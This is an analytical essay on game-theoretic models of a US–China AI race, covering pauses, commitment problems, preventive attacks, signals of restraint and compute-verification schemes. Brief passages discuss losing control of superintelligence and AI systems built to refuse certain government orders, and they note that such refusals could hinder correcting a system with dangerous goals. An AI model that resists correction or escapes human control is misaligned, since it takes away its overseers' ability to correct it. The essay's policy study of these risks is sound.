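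The two governments may also hold different beliefs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. One expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest and keep control of its systems, which amounts to a high *W* and a low risk. Another expects humanity to lose control, and a third expects neither domination nor extinction. If one government belongs to the first camp and the other to the second, the less worried government decides the outcome. For example, if at parity one government puts *C* at 5 and the other at 1, and both accept the 15 percent, the second races whatever the first does. The first would gladly have joined a pause but races in response, even though their average *C* of 3 is well above the threshold.

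The prospects for a pause are worse if each state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose each government thinks its own racing carries a 5 percent risk and its rival's 15 percent. The threshold for a mutual pause is then 6.8, and there is no longer any *C* at which a state pauses alone, because by racing it might keep the more dangerous side from winning. Greater fear of a catastrophe now strengthens the case for racing. Tan finds the same effect and calls the extra incentive a saviour premium. In Tan's terms, if a catastrophe costs 200, a difference of five percentage points in believed safety cancels the whole cost of deployment. Tan notes that leaders of AI companies have publicly reasoned this way. If governments do so too, a campaign that raises alarm about AI in general could backfire unless it also persuades each side that its own programme is unsafe. Joint testing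 might help by showing both sides the same failures in their own systems.

### More competitors, and a race that doesn't stop

Extra competitors make a pause harder to sustain. Roussel and colleagues expect this but don't calculate it. Their formula extends easily to three equal states. Each would win a safe race only a third of the time, so it gives up less by breaking the pause. The *C* needed for a state to join a general pause rises from 1.59 to 2.45, and the *C* needed for it to pause while the other two race rises from 8.86 to about 12. With five states, a general pause needs a *C* of 3.1.

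It is hard to say how many states the model should include. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes could not have competed at the frontier, but an agreement that held back the two leaders for years would give some of them time to catch up.

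A weak competitor may not behave as it does in the four-worlds model. In that model, even a follower that is far behind races if *C* is below about 4.2, because the risk is the only downside to racing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a follower that isn't very capable, or isn't very hostile to the leader, avoids a risky technology unless it catches up. The difference matters most when the gap is large. At a gap of 0.5, racing raises the follower's chance of winning from 0.7 percent to only 2.9 percent, and the ordinary expense of a crash programme could easily outweigh that gain.

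All of these calculations also ignore what happens after the first superintelligence arrives. If the first arrival doesn't bring domination, the loser may finish its own system, perhaps with stolen technology. Second place is then worth more, which lowers *W* and makes a pause easier to accept. But the world also runs the risk twice, and two independent 15 percent risks combine to nearly 28 percent. Each state also has less reason to be careful, because its own caution protects it from only part of the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues model this for states that don't know their own capabilities. In their formula, with enmity at 0.9, both states choose a safety level 45 percent lower when the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's than when only the winner's matters. Better security against theft would reduce the second risk, but it would also make first place more valuable.

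## Why rivals doubt each other's promises when power is shifting

In the four-worlds model, a leader would gain by paying its follower to pause. The follower might still refuse, because it would have to stop now and collect part of the payment later, when the leader might be strong enough to keep everything. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because everyone knows that one party will later have the reason and the power to break it. At worst, the state that is losing power attacks before it becomes too weak to do so.

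### Why states fight when a bargain would be cheaper

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach it. A model from Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, illustrates the puzzle. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, the challenger would win a war 60 percent of the time, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the value. War is then worth 48 to the challenger and 32 to the defender. If the defender hands over 48, it keeps 52, gaining the 20 that war would have destroyed. Even if the challenger were certain to win, the defender would do better to give up 80 and keep 20 than to fight and lose everything.

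Fearon finds two convincing reasons why such bargains fail. The first is that leaders have private information about their own strength and resolve, and an incentive to bluff about it. The second is the commitment problem. Some disputes may also concern indivisible things, but Fearon thinks this explains little, because states can usually add side payments or take turns.

The more familiar explanation for war is private information, which suggests that rivals should tell each other more. Powell doubts that this is always enough to prevent it. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, even though each side usually knows the other's strength well after a few years of fighting. In 1939 Britain moved toward war as it became surer of what Hitler wanted, because it was unwilling to give him that.

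A shift in power can prevent a bargain even when neither side hides anything. Suppose two states have 100 to divide today and another 100 tomorrow, and the winner of a war today would take both. The declining state would win with 70 percent probability and lose 20 in the fighting, so war is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to it. If it waits, its chance of winning falls to 10 percent and it would lose 10 in the fighting, so a war over tomorrow's 100 would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0. The rising state would then have no reason to give it anything. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 to the declining state, even if the rising state hands over everything today, so the declining state attacks.

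The rising state would much rather avoid this. If it also loses 20 by fighting, it expects only 40 from war. Suppose it offered 100 today and 40 tomorrow. The declining state would get 140 and the rising state 60, each 20 more than from war. But tomorrow the rising state can keep the 40, and its rival will have no threat left to enforce the deal. If the shift in power is large and fast enough, Powell argues, the rising state is certain to want to break its promise.

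The speed of the shift matters because the rising state can hand over only so much at a time. In this model, the declining state fights if its value of war falls by more in one period than the rising state can hand over in that period. Here the value falls by 120 and the rising state can hand over only 100, so the declining state fights. Powell (2004) had already found the same combination of limited resources, unenforceable promises and rapid change in models of coups and secessionist civil wars.

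Changing any one number far enough makes peace possible:

| Quantity | In the example | Peace possible at | Equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment tomorrow that the rising state cannot withhold | 0 | 20 | Binding guarantee |
| Declining state's chance of winning tomorrow | 10% | 30% | Slower development, or a smaller lead |
| Declining state's chance of winning today | 70% | 60% | Better-protected data centres |
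| Declining state's cost of war today | 20 | 40 | Threat of retaliation |
| Probability that power shifts at all | 100% | 67% | Doubt that AI will be decisive |

(The last row assumes that if power doesn't shift, the declining state would still win 70 percent of the time tomorrow, at a cost of 10.)

A binding guarantee therefore needs to cover only part of the future. In this example, it has to secure a fifth of tomorrow's 100, provided the declining state gets everything today.

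Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. If a state has to keep arming forever to deter an attack, it may prefer to fight once and remove the threat. At a discount rate of 10 percent, spending 5 a year forever costs as much as paying 50 today, so a war that cost 40 and was sure to end the threat would be cheaper. An AI arms race could create the same temptation if each side had to keep spending indefinitely to stay safe.

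The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. It implies that rising states should keep the peace, since they will be stronger later. But Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War. Karl Mueller, writing in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, instead treats Japan's attack in 1941 as an act of strategic desperation. If scholars can describe the same state as rising or desperate depending on the period they look at, such cases are a weak test of the theory.

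### Racing on its own assumptions

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman apply this logic to superintelligence. They identify two assumptions behind the argument for racing: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put survival first. They ask what would follow if both were true, without defending either.

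A rival that accepted the assumptions behind the argument for racing would see the project as a threat to its existence and would have reason to stop it. It might use cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. A state could race without this risk only if its rivals were unaware of the stakes, if it could hide the project, or if its rivals thought they could win. But the argument assumes that rivals are aware of the stakes, and a project this large would be very hard to hide. If rivals think they can win, the race is close and victory is far from assured.

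Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew too fast for rivals to catch up or intervene, and that developers are most likely to lose control when growth is that fast. They also argue that a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to the state that built it. Even if the developers kept control, they would gain enormous power at home, which Katzke and Futerman think would probably undermine American democracy.

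The argument about war works best against people who are sure that superintelligence would be decisive. A government that sees a 30 percent chance of this might still race as insurance, because building data centres is much cheaper than fighting a war. A rival with the same belief would be well below the 67 percent threshold at which the declining state attacks in the example. So at some levels of belief, governments race but don't attack each other, and the argument about war doesn't cover these cases. The argument about control doesn't have this gap, because control is hardest to keep in the scenarios where winning would matter most.

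Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that states would attack a project that threatened to dominate them, and try to use that threat of attack to create stability, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Rivals might begin with cyberattacks and, if those failed, strike data centres. As with nuclear deterrence, they hope nobody will have to carry out the threat.

Like the sabotage in Root's model, this threat can make a deal possible. In the earlier example of dividing 100, A expected 70 without a deal and B expected 35. Suppose B could sabotage A's project half the time, and sabotage would leave A with 20. A would then expect 45 without a deal. If B still expected 35, their expectations would total 80, leaving 20 for them to divide in a deal.

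This works only if A believes that B would attack and that the attack would do enough damage. Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues gives reasons to doubt both. An attacker could hide a small act of sabotage, but it may not achieve much. Crippling the large American AI industry by physical attack would take far more than a few strikes that kill hardly anyone, and the attacker would have to reckon with the US nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and co-authors suggest leaving AI facilities vulnerable to reassure rivals. Mueller replies that this would be hard to arrange because the American industry is spread over many sites and mostly privately owned. It would also conflict with protecting data centres, which is another way to discourage an attack.

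### How likely is a preventive attack?

A preventive attack aims to weaken a rival before it becomes more dangerous. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such an attack is over AI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, put Hendrycks and co-authors at the high end of the range. At the low end they put researchers at RAND, who in their article list six ways AI could cause a major war and argue that it probably won't.

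Much depends on whether AI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way across all forms of power indefinitely. Fearon argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that this is unlikely against a nuclear-armed state. The leading state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. For a first strike, it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at about the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could test in advance. Even with just 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, the operation would succeed about 37 percent of the time.

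A state worried about missile defence could also smuggle bombs into its rival's territory or hide them on the seabed. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but Fearon thinks its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. In the two-period example, a nuclear deterrent would let the declining state keep some of its threat in the second period, and a threat worth 20 is enough for peace.

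Fearon concedes that an AI able to control the minds of a country's leaders would overturn this argument, though he considers such abilities fanciful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is less willing to set limits on what superintelligence could do, and compares people who speculate about those limits to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives a government no way to estimate how likely a first strike is to succeed.

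A government could also attack because of a false belief about what AI can do. Mueller argues that leaders' expectations of AI matter more than its actual capabilities, and so advises the leading state not to exaggerate AI's military potential. Companies looking for investors have an incentive to exaggerate it. But China might not want to stop American progress. It could let US companies go first, steal or copy their results and try to put them to better use, in which case an attack would hurt its own plans.

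*Triple Risk* adds that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less careful about losing control of it but also less likely to start a war. It is hard to imagine either power attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. They might react differently if a rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves, given that the US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to turn into a war.

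### Signals of restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the US could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. They call this restraint. Unlike a pause, restraint would let the US keep developing AI, but the US would promise not to use it to "trample" other countries.

Their appendix describes a game between State A, which is about to gain a decisive advantage, and State B. A is either restrained or aggressive, and B doesn't know which. First A sends a signal. B then either starts a preventive war, in which each side loses *c*, or waits. If B waits, A gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. If A does, B loses *V*_B. An aggressive A gains *V*_D from exploitation, while a restrained A gains nothing.

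Suppose *c* is 20, *V*_D is 60 and *V*_B is 100. B attacks if it thinks the chance of exploitation is greater than *c*/*V*_B, or 20 percent. For a nuclear war, *c* might be 80, and B would then attack only above 80 percent. But if B could try sabotage with a *c* of 5 and an even chance of success, the threshold would be 10 percent. This may be why preventive war looks unlikely between nuclear powers while covert sabotage doesn't.

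Patell and Guest compare four kinds of costly signal, which they take from the political scientist Kai Quek:

| Signal | When A pays | Cost at which an aggressive A holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it exploits its advantage | 60 |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | No cost is enough |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | No cost is enough |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it holds back | 60 |

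Leaders tie their hands when they make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. If the penalty for breaking it is at least 60, an aggressive A gains nothing by doing so, so B can wait without knowing which kind of government it faces. The promise doesn't reveal A's intentions, because an aggressive A would make it too. The appendix describes one exception, in which an aggressive A fears leaving its advantage unused at least as much as it fears war, perhaps because B could catch up. If the penalty were 80 or more, this A would rather accept war than make the promise. B could then identify an aggressive A by its refusal to promise, but would go to war with it.

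Sunk costs, such as money spent on mobilising troops, fail to reassure B because an aggressive government gains more from avoiding a war than a restrained one does. A restrained A would spend up to 20 on a signal that prevented a war. An aggressive A would spend up to 80, because peace would also give it the chance to gain 60 later. It would therefore match anything a restrained A was willing to spend, and B would learn nothing from the signal. Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base, fail for the same reason.

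A reducible cost works like a deposit that A gets back if it keeps its promise. It doesn't depend on voters or foreign governments to punish A afterwards. But in the appendix, A also loses the deposit if B attacks anyway. With a deposit of 60, A would lose 80 in a war instead of 20.

### When power or intentions change

A shift in power weakens all four signals. Suppose AI raises the gain from exploitation from 60 to 600. A penalty or deposit of 60 would no longer deter an aggressive A, which would now accept up to 620 in sunk or installment costs. A restrained A would still accept no more than 20.

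The penalty for breaking a public promise might also shrink. American voters might not mind if their government broke a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited, and other states might no longer have the power to punish the United States. A deposit that a country would forfeit by breaking its promise might look enormous today but could be trivial once AI had transformed its economy, or the country might be strong enough to take the deposit back by force.

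Intentions can change too, because elections bring in new leaders and existing leaders may want more once domination is within reach. Patell and Guest use *p* for the probability that a restrained government becomes aggressive before it gains its advantage. B then attacks if *p* is greater than *c*/*V*_B, which is 20 percent here, even if it is sure the present government is sincere. If each change of government carried a 10 percent chance of a lasting turn to aggression, the cumulative chance would be 19 percent after two changes and 27 percent after three.

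According to the appendix, this can also undo a signal that ties A's hands, but the problem arises in fewer cases than its calculation suggests. A penalty of 60 is large enough to stop an aggressive government, so it should also stop a government that becomes aggressive later, unless the new leaders value domination at more than 60. The same is true of a deposit. Sunk and installment costs would not restrain the next leaders, even if they could prove that today's leaders were sincere.

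The most demanding option is a foreclosure guarantee, which makes exploitation impossible instead of just deterring it. The US might build only AI systems that lack the most threatening military abilities, or systems that refuse to use those abilities even when the government orders them to. As long as nobody could undo the guarantee, it would hold even if the gains from exploitation grew or a new president took office.

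Patell and Guest acknowledge several difficulties. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably, and anyone with access to a model can cheaply retrain it to comply. To verify the guarantee, rivals would need evidence about every powerful system they knew of and confidence that there were no hidden ones. A harmless research system could also invent something that the military could use without further help from AI. AI systems help to build their successors, so each one would have to refuse to work on a successor that lacked the same guarantee. Such refusals could make it harder to correct a system with dangerous goals, or could lock in bad rules for good.

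### What the US could do now

Several weaker measures need no new technology. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how AI systems should behave. The government could adopt a policy against first strikes and appoint officials with a record of restraint. It could also stop using a waiver that limits what most members of Congress learn about secret weapons programmes.

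Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike or a covert attack, though the wording would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. An AI-run attack might involve none of them and end much sooner.

Diplomatic assurances are easy to give, so a single one is weak evidence of a rival's intentions. Regular talks are more useful because they can show whether those intentions are changing and whether the rival is considering an attack. Some diplomatic measures could also backfire. New rules for weapons designed by AI, for example, might convince a rival that such weapons are on the way.

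Patell and Guest don't expect any one of these steps to be enough, but several together might be if B is uncertain. Suppose B thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 percent chance that the US would get it first, and a 60 percent chance that the US would then abuse it. The chance of being trampled is the product of these, about 25 percent, which is above the 20 percent threshold. If new rules and appointments lowered the chance of abuse to 45 percent, the total would fall to 19 percent and B would wait. If B were certain that the US would gain a decisive advantage, the US would have to lower the chance of abuse to 20 percent, which is far harder. The reassurance might not have to last forever if B expects to catch up.

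The stronger measures are speculative. Controls built into AI chips could limit what systems can do, but might take several years to develop. As a deposit, the US could keep many AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the US broke its promise. This avoids setting a date for returning the deposit, after which the US would be free to attack. But the chips would have to be worth at least as much to the US as domination.

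"Active shields" are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Both sides would have reason to look for ways to fool their sensors, so a simpler rule, such as disabling a missile when it enters a particular country's airspace, might be easier to agree on. Another idea is to automatically shut down important American assets if the US strikes first, for example by cutting the power to military data centres. Similarly, under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic shutdown would be riskier, because an enemy could try to fake the evidence that triggers it.

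Shields and shutdowns also wouldn't reassure anyone if the US could secretly build replacements without the same limits. Patell and Guest think the US is very unlikely to accept such constraints today, and are unsure whether it should. They consider only what the US could do alone, but suggest that several countries might be able to make stronger commitments together.

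## What verification must achieve, and how long an agreement can last

A government can rely on a rival's promise more easily if it can check whether the rival is keeping it. But a check is only useful if it exposes a breach while there is still time to respond. Two detailed proposals set out what governments would inspect. The economist Li Gan uses a model to estimate how quickly inspectors would have to find a violation and what that would cost, and to explain why the task gets harder the longer a pause lasts.

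### Two designs for a verified slowdown

Plan A, the scenario with a US–China pause from 2035 to 2040, comes from *AI 2040*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The nonprofit presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its team puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

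Under Plan A, each government regulates its own companies and the others check the results, with no global regulator. The US and China agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities and raise it together until the pause in the mid-2030s. A consortium decides which of the developers' published algorithms are too dangerous to use.

The inspections focus on chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then trace existing chips through sales records and look for large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity. Finally, they move the chips to licensed sites that the other side's auditors can enter. The planners expect to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. According to 80,000 Hours, the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps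 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

If one side cheats, the other disables or destroys the data centres the cheater has built since the deal. The aim is to return both countries to roughly the computing power they had before the deal. The US might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's machines without attacking the other's territory. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the rival.

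Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a stricter system in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The US and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The upper limit is low by current standards, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

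Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one.

The MIRI draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would undermine the limits on chips. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued, after about four years a training run at the lower threshold could match today's runs at the upper one. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that permitted training used only approved methods. The drafters think this is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

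Penalties in the MIRI draft start with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and members could then disrupt a forbidden project by other means. The restrictions might last for decades. The draft suggests lifting them only when researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and governments have strong controls on misuse.

The two designs take opposite approaches to new ideas. Publication under Plan A makes dangerous research easier to spot, but it also gives every covert project access to the latest methods. The consortium can forbid a company to use an algorithm, but it can't stop a hidden laboratory that has already learned the algorithm from using it. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic argued that open research would probably lead to an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, replied that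 restricting what researchers may say to each other would also make it harder for the public to assess the risks.

### The chips that inspectors miss

A country can show inspectors what a declared data centre is doing, but it can't easily prove that it has no undeclared ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists this among the main difficulties of checking compliance with an AI agreement.

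Smuggling could leave many chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power, so the total would be about 2 million. To leave only 1.5 percent of that total (30,000 chips) unaccounted for, inspectors would have to find every legal chip and over 95 percent of the smuggled ones.

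A result that met Plan A's target would still be a serious failure under the MIRI draft. Thirty thousand chips is almost 1,900 times the draft's limit for an unmonitored site. At the speed assumed above, that many chips could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day.

By 2029 the chips smuggled before 2026 will probably be a much smaller share of the total. The MIRI drafters reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. Plan A gives more weight to the share, because a hidden project has to get ahead of legal projects with far more computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A calculates that a project with the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

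The AI Futures Project estimates that the covert project in its scenario has a less than 10 percent chance of staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. One reader of its blog objected that China could gain from signing and cheating even if the covert project failed, because the agreement would still slow the US. The objection is fair, because a project with little chance of winning is unattractive only if its risks and other downsides outweigh its likely benefits, and that depends on what happens to a country that gets caught. The team says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it still has "substantial uncertainty".

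### How long a rival needs to catch up

*Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan's paper, starts with a leader and a follower that have both stopped advancing their capabilities. The follower then secretly resumes. It progresses through its own research, at speed *a*, and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap *G* each month. If *a* and δ stay constant, the follower catches up after

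*T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)

months. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, because there is less left to learn, so the leader stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. A follower that is six months behind and relies only on its own research catches up in six months. If it gets 80 percent of its initial progress from diffusion, it needs 12.

Gan uses a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, both based on the AI Futures Project's judgments. In the full model, research speeds up as computing power grows and AI improves, and diffusion initially provides 81 percent of the follower's progress.

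The response window is the time a compliant country has to detect a secret advance and respond before the advance becomes decisive. Gan calculates the leader's window as the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. If the leader can restart immediately, its window is 12 months at the start of the pause.

### How much monitoring deters a cheat

Gan assigns each country a payoff for each of four outcomes:

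| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Breakout: it advances and its rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Cooperation: both pause | 2.5 |
| Contested race: both advance | 1.0 |
| Waiting: it pauses while its rival advances | 0.6 |

These figures combine the value of survival, the value of controlling advanced AI, and the cost of development. Survival is worth 1 and full control another 4, which the countries split equally if both pause or both advance. The risk of a catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that advances alone.

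Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. With monitoring, inspectors find a secret advance at an average rate of *m* times a month. The chance that they miss it during a window of *w* months is e^(−*mw*). If they find it in time, the other country restarts and the cheat gets only 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because the other country gets 1.0 by racing and would get only 0.6 by waiting.

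A country complies if cheating is worth no more than cooperation:

1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) + 3.2e^(−*mw*) ≤ 2.5

With a 12-month window, *m* has to be at least 0.0319. At that minimum, inspectors have a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time, and on average they would need about 31 months to find one. Deterrence works at such low odds because a cheat gains 0.7 if it succeeds but loses 1.5 if inspectors catch it.

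The countries must also be willing to pay for the inspections. Before monitoring costs, each one gains 1.5 from cooperating rather than racing. Monitoring costs it 27*m*, so it accepts an *m* of up to 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The required 0.0319 costs 0.86 and leaves each country with 1.64, more than the 1.0 from racing.

Deterring cheating takes much less monitoring than reliably detecting it. With enough monitoring to deter, a country that cheats anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would require an *m* of 0.19, more than three times the level the countries would pay for. Even if they spent the entire gain from cooperation on inspections, they would catch only 49 percent of cheats in time. A government that has underestimated how much its rival wants to win would therefore have little protection.

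### Why time runs out

In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months and keeps doubling during the pause. The later a country cheats, the more computing power it has and the less time it needs to catch up, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed. This differs from Powell's shifts in power because the visible balance between the two countries stays the same.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
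|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would be better off racing than paying for the inspections. They reach that point at month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months. A fixed time limit for detecting violations can also become too long. Inspectors who take ten months to find a violation are quick enough at the start of the pause, but too late for a secret advance that began in month 12.

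Several changes would move the date:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
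| The leader would get 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |

(After month 31.8, the 36-month pause in the example would end before a cheat could catch up, so this part of the model no longer applies.)

Cheaper monitoring extends the agreement most, by nearly 13 months. Matched safety research, in which the follower agrees to do as much safety research as the leader and inspectors check that it does, adds less than seven months. The extra research reduces the risk of a catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent, so both countries have more to lose if the agreement fails. Matched research still helps if checking it raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27 percent.

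Similar rivals find it harder to keep an agreement. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months using only its own research. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The agreement can't start at the original price of monitoring, but it can at half that price.

If the countries are equally capable, whichever one cheats moves ahead at once, so the outcome depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead equivalent to six months' progress at full speed is decisive, the agreement is never possible. If it takes 12 months' progress, cooperation can last until month 12.4.

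This is a problem for Plan A, which is meant to let other countries catch up. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that China would have access to the same algorithms as the US and nearly as much computing power. China is currently behind, so an enforced tie is one of its main reasons to sign. But in Gan's model, the more equal the two become, the less time each has to respond to cheating. The terms that persuade China to join could therefore make the agreement harder to keep.

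Plan A's pause lasts five years, far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example, but Plan A also slows the growth of computing power. By month 18.9 of Gan's example, computing power has grown about ninefold. According to Forethought, Plan A would let it grow by a factor of 1.3 to 2 each year from 2034 to 2040. At a rate in the middle of that range, ninefold growth takes nearly five years. This comparison is rough, and it assumes that the response window is still 12 months when the pause begins. The window could be much shorter if the countries have built up far more computing power by then.

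Politics could also end an agreement sooner. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear treaties START and New START lasted for decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undermined them, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. This is one reason Plan A aims to finish its work within a decade or two.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the national payoffs as an illustration and has no evidence for them. The dates are sensitive to such assumptions. When Gan applies the much higher risks of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. If the follower cheats at the start, the leader would rather stay paused than race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter it from cheating. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research has made a race less deadly, and the agreement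 is possible only from then until month 10.4.

If the risk from full-speed development is 25 percent instead of 75, the threat to retaliate is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth less. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement is possible only until month 0.1. Raising governments' estimates of the danger can therefore make them more willing to pay for inspections but less willing to retaliate.

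Gan also assumes that the leader loses its strategic position once the follower passes it, even temporarily. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the beginning overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months, but then slows down because it has nobody to learn from. The leader still reaches the final stage of development first, at month 39.6. The window therefore matters only if the follower could do something decisive with its temporary lead, such as disabling the leader's data centres.

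Even where the agreement is possible, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, as in a trust game, so two countries could pay for inspections and still race. Inspectors in the model also never raise false alarms, but in reality a false alarm could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. The exact month is therefore much less reliable than the general result that the window shrinks as computing power grows.

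### When inspections reveal secrets

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. As *Agreements Have a Clock* notes, Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. For example, a list of data centres that helps an inspector would also help an enemy choose targets. An audit of AI training could reveal algorithms or military projects.

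Gan's figures show how little exposure might prevent a deal. At the start of the pause, each country is 0.64 better off cooperating than racing, after paying for monitoring. That gain falls to 0.30 by month 12 and 0.04 by month 18. If either country thinks inspections would harm its security by more than this gain, it refuses. Secrecy would therefore become a bigger obstacle as the gain shrank, even if inspectors asked to see nothing new.

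Better technology could ease the conflict. Inspectors could record a data centre's inputs and outputs, then rerun only a small random sample of its computations to see whether the results match. If they rerun one in a thousand, a cheater who needs 5,000 forbidden computations has less than a 1 percent chance of escaping notice.

The two sides would still have to agree on whose computer to use, because an inspector's machine could leak the host's secrets and the host could rig its own. Cryptographic proofs might eventually let a data centre show that it ran an approved program without revealing the program or the data, but producing them takes far more computation than running the program.

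*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares chips that report their own location with an older method, sending inspectors to data centres to count the chips and install cameras. Inspections could start immediately, but they require physical access that governments may not want to give. *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends investing soon in research to reduce the cost of verification and the security concerns. Gan's results support this, since halving the cost extends the agreement by about a year. The research can also begin before anyone has agreed to a pause.

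### Inspectors or locks?

Governments could also modify AI chips to help check or control how people use them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes these modifications, known as hardware-enabled mechanisms. Some would only report information, such as a chip's location. Others could enforce a limit by blocking forbidden tasks or shutting the chip down when permission expires.

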